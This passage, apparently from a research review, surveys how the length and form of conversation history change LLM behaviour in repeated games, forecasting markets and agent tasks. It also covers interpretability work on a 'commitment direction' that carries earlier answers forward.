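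When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards. When they had it make this prediction before each choice, it started alternating in round 5. Having the history in the prompt was therefore not enough for GPT-4 to use it when choosing.

### One-shot and repeated play

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 roles such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless trader. The model played a one-shot dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It was more cooperative in the repeated game, and it responded to the other player's behaviour when given a cooperative or altruistic role.

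Giving money away and cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma are different decisions, so the difference between the games cannot show the effect of history. A cleaner comparison keeps the game the same and changes only how much history the model receives.

### How many rounds should the model see?

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with seven open-weight models and four games. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt showed them the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The models were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and they wrote out their reasoning before each move. The researchers ran each setting three times.

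The table shows some of the cooperation rates. In the public goods game, players can put money into a pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. In the trust game, one player can invest in another, who can then return some of the gains.

| Game | Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
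| | GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Public goods | Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Trust | Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 51% | 33% | 7% |

With no history, every round is an independent query. Adding two rounds of history greatly increased cooperation in all five rows. In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation then stayed high however long the history was. In the other 18, it was 3 to 85 percentage points lower with 80 rounds than with two. A researcher who compared only independent queries with an 80-round history would conclude that history hardly affects GPT-OSS-120B in the public goods game.

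The low rates without history also depend on the models writing out their reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, models queried independently earned at least 87% of the payoff for full cooperation when they gave only their decisions, and between 50% and 83% when they also wrote their reasoning. Two players who always defect would earn 50%.

Longer records also made some runs turn out very differently from one another. In the traveler's dilemma, where players claim an amount of money and the lower claimant gets a bonus, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time on average when it could see 40 rounds of history. The standard deviation was 47 points, so one of the three runs must have been mostly cooperative and the other two mostly uncooperative. The runs started from the same instructions, so this looks like path dependence, though three runs are very few.

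### Why a longer record can lower cooperation

A longer record can make it harder for players to return to cooperation after a defection. Suppose two players always cooperate if their record contains no defections, and otherwise each independently cooperates half the time. After one defection, both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds. If the record covers two rounds, they need two such rounds in a row to clear it, which takes about 20 rounds on average. If it covers 40, they need 40 in a row, which will practically never happen.

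Either the defections or the extra text could cause the decline in this example. Liu and colleagues tested this in the trust game by keeping 80 rounds in view and replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so length alone does not explain the decline. But the replacement changed both players' moves, so the models may have cooperated because the partner looked trustworthy or because they themselves appeared to have always cooperated.

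In another test, a player who saw two rounds of history played against one who saw 80. With Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the player who saw 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less. The partner's behaviour cannot explain this gap, because the player who saw two rounds cooperated more despite having the less cooperative partner.

Models often did worse when they wrote out their reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7% of trust-game decisions with reasoning and in all of them without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model more room to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. But not every model did worse with reasoning, as GPT-OSS-120B's payoffs in the same game fell even further without it.

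Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which a very long memory also reduced cooperation among people.

### Why studies of memory length disagree

Training may explain some of the differences between models. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of small open-weight models at three stages: after learning to predict text, after training on example replies, and after a final stage that rewards preferred or correct answers. Copies of each model played 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last 40.

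Across six games, the longer record lowered cooperation by an average of 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third. Cooperation increased in five of the seven families at the first stage and decreased in all seven at the other two. A study could therefore find a clear effect of memory length in chat models but almost none in raw text predictors.

An older experiment found the opposite effect. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected. With the full history in the prompt, Llama 2 gradually returned to full cooperation after round 50, but with only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The length of the history had no such effect on Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

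The opponents probably explain why cooperation rose with a longer record in one study and fell in the other. Llama 2 faced a player that always defected, so it had nothing to gain by cooperating, and no cycle of retaliation could start because the opponent never reacted. Its return to cooperation therefore looks more like a failure to use a long text than like forgiveness. Fontana and colleagues also found that Llama 2 struggled to add up points from the record until they put the totals in the prompt. In *The Memory Curse*, the opponents did react, and both players would have earned more by cooperating for longer. The longer record hurt the models in both studies.

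Whom the history describes also matters. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) included a setting where the model's opponent changed every round. The model had a memory and was told that its opponents changed, but the opponents had no memory. Several models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people in comparable experiments. These models may be responding to what earlier opponents did, or cooperating by default. Comparing their choices with those they make in independent queries would help to distinguish the two explanations.

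### Chat or summary?

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) directly compared a cumulative chat with a written summary, usually a table. The models played drivers who repeatedly chose a route through a network, and each route slowed as more drivers used it. In *equilibrium*, no driver can save time by switching routes.

The models came closer to equilibrium with the summary than with the chat. The chat also contained their earlier replies, with the reasoning behind each choice, so the two histories differed in content as well as format.

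Play was also steadier when each model saw only its own past routes rather than everyone's. Copies of one model probably react alike to the same information, so if they all read that 13 of 18 drivers took the lower route, too many may switch to the upper one in the next round. Telling each model how far its payoff fell short of the best route's, instead of only its own payoff, also made play steadier.

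### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

In markets, many players affect each other through the price. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, had six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price for 50 rounds. Apart from a little random noise, the average forecast determined the actual price:

positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

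negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast).

The positive version resembles a stock market, where people who expect a higher price buy more and push it up. The negative one resembles farming, where farmers who expect a high price produce more, which lowers the price. Both have an equilibrium price of 60. If everyone forecasts 50, the price is about 50.5 with positive feedback and 69.5 with negative feedback. If they then all forecast 69.5 in the negative market, the next price is about 51.

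The models always saw every past price and all their own past forecasts. The researchers varied whether one, three or five of a model's earlier messages, including its reasoning, stayed in the conversation. GPT-4's markets settled only when three or five messages were kept. With negative feedback, settling took about 10 to 15 rounds, compared with at most ten for people.

It is unclear why GPT-4 needed its older reasoning when it was given all the numbers. With only one earlier message, it may have had little sign that its method kept failing. The study also cannot show whether each GPT-4 forecaster did worse with one message or whether small errors grew as the six reacted to each other.

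With positive feedback and three earlier messages, GPT-3.5 produced bubbles that lasted longer than those in human markets. In one of them, prices stopped rising in round 39, when one forecaster lowered its forecast by 2.5 even though it had written that prices would keep rising. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute this mismatch to random sampling. The change lowered the average forecast by only about 0.4, but the other forecasters gradually followed, and the price fell for the rest of the run.

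### Trading with notes from earlier rounds

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) gave models a more elaborate memory. Twenty copies of a model traded a stock for 30 rounds. Each round, the stock paid an average dividend of 0.70 and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.70/0.05 = 14. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. Human traders often create bubbles in this kind of market.

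Each round used a fresh prompt with a record of past prices, orders and trades. The prompt also contained the model's reflections on the practice rounds and two files it had written in earlier rounds, one for plans and one for insights. The model therefore partly determined what its written history contained.

Most models kept the price close to 14. The root-mean-square error was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 had larger errors, at 4.2 and 5.1, and both produced bubbles, though GPT-3.5's never burst. The average price in human markets had an error of about 21.

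Henning and colleagues did not vary the memory, so their results cannot show whether the notes prevented larger bubbles. The instructions repeatedly stated that shares would end up worth 14, which may have been enough to prevent them. Removing the two files while keeping the market record would test what the notes added. When six different models traded together, one of three markets still produced a noticeable bubble, so the same setup could lead to quite different runs.

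### Replaying the other player's moves

An experimenter can separate the effect of the record from the effect of an opponent's reactions by fixing the opponent's moves in advance. In the GPT-4 experiment, the scripted player cooperated from round 2 whatever GPT-4 did, so its reactions cannot explain why GPT-4 kept defecting. But by round 10, the record contained one defection by the scripted player and eight by GPT-4 itself, and either could have influenced GPT-4's choice in that round.

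A replay experiment can separate these. The experimenter writes ten moves for the other player and asks the model for its choice in round 11, many times with each of these records:

| What the model sees | What a comparison with the first row measures |
|---|---|
| Both players' ten moves | – |
| The other player's moves only | The effect of seeing its own past |
| The same moves by the other player, with different moves for the model | The effect of which moves it appears to have made |
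| No record | The effect of the whole record |

The second row must also leave out the model's payoffs, because they can reveal its moves. If the other player cooperated and the model earned 10, the model must have defected. The experimenter should also avoid taking the ten moves from a game in which the other player was retaliating. If the model's own defection in round 4 is missing, the other player's defection in round 5 looks unprovoked, which may affect the model's choice.

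*Coopshift* contains the closest existing test. It asked models at the second and third stages of training for a single decision in the same saved public goods games, with the record of earlier moves shown or hidden. When the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 and 22 percentage points. No partner could react to these decisions, so the drop must come from the record or the longer prompt. But hiding the record removed both sides' moves, so the test does not isolate the effect of the model's own past moves.

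A second test in *Coopshift* used scripted histories, including one in which only the model had cooperated and one in which only its partners had. Comparing these with the histories in which everyone or no one cooperated would show how much the model's own moves matter when its partners' moves stay the same, but the main results average over all the histories.

To measure the effect of the other player's reactions, the experimenter forces the model to cooperate or defect in round 1, then lets it play on against either a live opponent or recorded moves. Suppose forcing defection instead of cooperation lowers the model's cooperation rate in round 10 from 80% to 30% against a live opponent, but only to 70% against recorded moves, which are the same in both cases. Then 10 of the 50 percentage points come from the model's own record, and the other 40 depend on the opponent's reaction. The recorded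 sequence should be short, because a model that defects and meets no retaliation may learn that defecting is safe.

The same method would work for the price forecasts. Researchers could give GPT-4 the prices from a finished human market one round at a time, along with either one or three of its earlier messages. If its forecasts were still far off with one message, the problem would be how each model forecasts. If they were accurate, the problem would be how the six forecasters affect each other.

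## What inside the model carries an earlier answer forward, and can it be removed?

The experiments described so far changed the text a model received and measured what it wrote next. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine and alter its internal calculations. Two studies from 2026 did this to find out how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer adds the outputs of *attention heads* and *MLPs* to this list (*How LLMs Are Persuaded*, 2026). Attention heads give each earlier token a weight and bring in information from the tokens with the highest weights, while MLPs process each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list after the final layer. The answer in round 1 can therefore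 affect the answer in round 2 only through attention.

### One word changed in 3,600 pairs of questions

Armstrong studied 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, using six yes/no questions about each of 120 entities, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. The questions about chess included "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess dangerous?". Asking every pair of different questions about an entity in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per entity, or 3,600 in total.

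The main system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn as its answer to the first question, then asked the second. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that one token, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer.

Armstrong measured the second answer in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of P(yes)/P(no). The effect of the first answer, called the *coupling*, is

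log-odds after "Yes" − log-odds after "No".

Suppose the coupling is 1. If the model has a 50% chance of answering yes after "No", it has a 73% chance after "Yes". If the chance after "No" is 99%, it rises only to 99.6%. The second case is common here, because in about two-thirds of the pairs used to test the chat models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when that question was asked alone.

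The first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. In 15 of the 19 chat models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for more than half the question pairs. Some of these decreases make sense. For example, a person who calls a tomato a fruit is less likely to call it a vegetable.

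### A direction shared across topics

Armstrong then compared the residual stream at the first answer after "Yes" and after "No". Subtracting the "No" list of numbers from the "Yes" list gives the question's *commitment direction*. For example, if the list had only two numbers and was (5, 2) after "Yes" and (1, 2) after "No", the commitment direction would be (4, 0), which runs along the first number.

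Armstrong measured how similar two questions' directions were using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have a higher coupling, with a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. The correlation was still between 0.27 and 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for similarity in the questions' wording and in the model's states before it answered.

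These correlations come from entities that were not used to choose which layer to examine. But all the entities in a domain shared the same six questions, so the result shows that the pattern extends to new foods or animals but doesn't show that it extends to new questions. The correlation was also weaker when the model was less certain, averaging 0.75 when the model was at least 99% sure of its second answer and 0.53 when it was less than 90% sure. A decision task with split baseline answers is more like the less certain case.

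To test whether the direction causes the effect, Armstrong averaged the directions of all the questions into one shared direction and removed it from the model's calculations. The removal set the amount of that direction to its average in ordinary text, for every token and across a band of layers. If that average is 3 in the two-number example, both (5, 2) and (1, 2) become (3, 2), so later layers receive the same numbers for both answers.

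Removing the shared direction left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. This is stronger evidence than the angles Simhi and colleagues measured, which only correlated with persistence.

The removal also affected the second question and the point where the model formed its new answer. When Armstrong removed the direction only at the first answer in a single layer, 16% to 88% of the coupling remained in the chat models, because later tokens already contained part of the answer. The study did not test a "Yes" from another speaker, so the direction may represent the word "Yes" in general rather than a view the model has committed to.

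### The same direction can have opposite effects

Armstrong describes each answer as "writing" the direction and later parts of the model as "reading" it. To study the reading, Armstrong kept the first answer at "No", added a fixed amount of the shared direction and checked how the second answer changed. If the model became less likely to say yes, it was reading the direction negatively.

This happened more often after chat training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, read the direction negatively for 0% to 21% of questions. In three matched pairs of base and chat models, the share rose from 0% to 49% for Mistral-7B, from 0% to 14% for Qwen3-4B and from 21% to 43% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later chat model built on the same base as Qwen3-4B, read it negatively for 96% of questions.

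The system prompt could matter just as much. With the same questions and forced answers, that later Qwen model had a positive coupling for 12% of pairs under the survey prompt and 81% when the prompt called it a helpful assistant instead. The share changed by at most 17 percentage points in the five other models that Armstrong tested with both prompts.

Two studies could therefore use the same model and history but different system prompts, and get opposite results on whether earlier answers make later ones more or less similar to them. This is a reason to test more than one system prompt before describing either effect as a property of the model.

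The ten most influential attention heads carried all of the coupling in the three smallest chat models, but only 28% to 40% of it in the two largest. Switching off a few heads may therefore not remove the coupling in a large model, even if it does in a small one.

### What removal costs

Removing the direction everywhere damaged some models. Armstrong measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. Perplexity rose by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 chat models, but became about 15 times as high in Gemma-2-27B, whose score on a general knowledge test also fell by 23 percentage points.

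Most of the damage came from changing the first token. Researchers call this token an *attention sink* because many models direct a large share of their attention to it, whatever it is. When Armstrong left it unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B, and at most 14% of the coupling remained.

Even then, the removal could change what a model said when it had no history. Sixteen chat models kept at least 90% of their yes/no answers to single questions after the removal, but Qwen3-4B kept only 66% and Qwen3-1.7B only 60%. In these two models, the shared direction seems to be part of what makes them answer yes or no in the first place, so removing it would change the baseline answers it was meant to recover.

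A researcher who wants to prevent carryover can use independent queries, which also work with closed models. Removing a direction would be more useful if a task needed the history but the researcher wanted to block the influence of the model's own answers. Armstrong did not test this case or measure how the removal affects tasks where later answers should be consistent with earlier ones. The study used one-word answers, two questions at a time and no payoffs, with reasoning switched off in the Qwen3 models.

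### Agents that copy their own moves

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* examined longer histories, in which a model takes dozens of actions in a game or a simulated home. When the model wrote each token of a reply, it paid particular attention to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies. This pattern appears as diagonal lines on a chart of attention weights. As the history grew, the model's attention to its own replies increased, while its attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

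We would expect this diagonal attention if the model treats its earlier replies as examples to copy. But agents often write in a fixed format, a thought followed by an action, so the same position in each reply tends to hold the same kind of content. Some of the diagonal attention may therefore reflect the format rather than the choice of action. The researchers do not claim to have proved that this attention causes worse performance.

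A maze experiment gives more direct evidence that early moves matter. The researchers placed Qwen3-8B at the same position in every run but varied the four moves in its history. One history led efficiently to that position (left, left, up, up), while the other went back and forth (right, left, right, left). The model then had 60 steps to reach the goal.

After the back-and-forth opening, a model given only its last six rounds reached the goal in two of 64 runs (3.1%). The four planted moves dropped out of that window after a few steps, but by then the model had added similar moves of its own. This is path dependence, so dropping old rounds one at a time may not end it. The two openings also gave the model different information about the maze, so imitation may not explain the whole effect.

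### Cutting the history and changing the model

The researchers compared four ways of managing the history:

- The model sees every earlier round.
- It sees a *window* of the last six rounds.
- The script lets the history grow to 12 rounds, then cuts it to the latest one and lets it grow again. The researchers call this *clipping*.
- The script clips the history in the same way but adds a summary of the deleted rounds, written by the model.

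Clipping and the six-round window give the model the same amount of history on average, but clipping regularly removes almost all of the model's earlier replies at once. In the maze, clipping raised the success rate after the bad opening from 3.1% to 32.8%.

The researchers also trained two models to imitate themselves less. At the same point in a task, they had the model choose an action once with the full history and once with only the last six rounds. They discarded cases where the two actions were identical. They then showed the model the six-round history and trained it to prefer the action it had chosen with that history over the one it had chosen with the full history. This requires no information about which action was better, because it assumes that a shorter history leads to less imitation. They collected 1,000 such pairs in each of eight environments and adjusted 0.4% of the model's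 parameters.

The table shows average scores out of 100 in the same eight environments, which include a maze, household tasks, online shopping and word and puzzle games.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clipping | Clipping with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 59.0 | 67.4 | 72.5 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
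| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 47.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Clipping improved on the six-round window by 4 points for Qwen and 5 for GPT-4o-mini, although the average length of the history was the same. For Llama, clipping and training each changed the result by less than a point. This may be because Llama was less prone to repetition to begin with. In the crafting game, it repeated its previous action 6% of the time, compared with 28% for Qwen.

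Diagonal attention fell as expected, by 7% with clipping and by more than 10% with training. Training also changed the models in other ways, so this does not show that lower diagonal attention produced the higher scores.

Cutting the history can also remove facts that the model needs. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on household tasks with the full history but 54.5 with clipping, probably because it could no longer see which places it had searched. In other cases, cutting the history helped by ending a loop. In one household task, Qwen concluded that the task was impossible and kept answering "exit" until the script deleted the earlier rounds.

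Adding a summary did not reliably help, and summaries can introduce new mistakes. In 15 failed attempts at a web research task, the researchers found that two-thirds of the summaries stated uncertain findings as definite. A summary is also written history, so an experimenter who uses one should check it against the original rounds.

### Copying, consistency or evidence?

An earlier answer can affect a later one in at least three ways. The model may copy a pattern in the text, stay consistent with a view it has stated, or use the earlier rounds as evidence about the current question.

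A model can copy an earlier answer without evaluating the question. Some attention heads, called *induction heads*, match the current text to a similar earlier passage and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If every earlier round ends with "Answer: 60, 40", these heads make "60, 40" more likely the next time "Answer:" appears. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the influence of past mistakes is related to the useful ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

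Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate consistency from the other two. In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer about a city's latitude much less often when it could see its first answer. They then repeated the experiment but told the model that the first answer came from another model. It changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, and the difference was not significant. Simple copying should not depend on whose answer it was, so this result favours consistency.

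They also tested whether text in the prompt simply outweighs what a model learned in training. They invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so the facts, like the earlier answer, came from the prompt. The model still changed its answer less often when its earlier answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

In the main experiment, seeing its earlier answer should not have changed the model's confidence, because the model had produced that answer from the same question and it added no information. But the model's confidence in its first choice was on average 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible and the advice was hidden, and almost exactly right when both were hidden.

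A model that reasons before it answers may be right to rely on its earlier answer if a script keeps the visible answer but deletes the reasoning. The answer is then the only remaining sign of what the model worked out. The same behaviour would look like stubbornness in Gemma.

Kumaran and colleagues also measured how the model used real evidence, in the form of advice with a stated accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

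(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as much as this rule recommends. In the example, that would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%. Supporting advice changed it only 1.1 times as much as recommended. A model can therefore stick too firmly to an answer it can see and still overreact to new information.

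None of the three explanations fits all of Armstrong's results. If the models had only been copying the previous word, a "Yes" would always have made another "Yes" more likely, but in most chat models it usually made one less likely. Consistency can explain why a "Yes" to one question leads to a "No" to another, but not why changing the system prompt reversed the effect in one model, since the questions still meant the same thing.

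In the survey version, the first answer may influence the second partly because it is evidence about the respondent. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult, and an adult who considers most politicians honest probably considers them trustworthy too. A researcher would want this kind of carryover from a simulated respondent. Under the assistant prompt, the model isn't told to simulate a person, so the first answer might matter for a different reason.

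In a decision task, an experimenter can look for each of these influences by changing one part of the history. The table uses the two-armed bandit and assumes the model has tried both buttons.

| Change to the history | If the model copies | If it stays consistent | If it uses evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute its earlier choices to another player | Little or no change | The earlier choices matter less | Little or no change |
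| Keep the choices but change the payoffs | No change | No change | It moves towards the button that now has the better record |
| Tell the model that the letters A and B have been swapped for the next round | It presses the same letter | It presses the same button under its new letter | It presses the button with the better record under its new letter |

A model may do all three at once, so the results would show how much each contributes. These contributions also affect which remedy to choose. If a model mostly copies, a summary of average payoffs may be enough. If it favors its earlier choices because they are its own, attributing them to another player may help. Cutting the history prevents both, but it also removes the record of payoffs.
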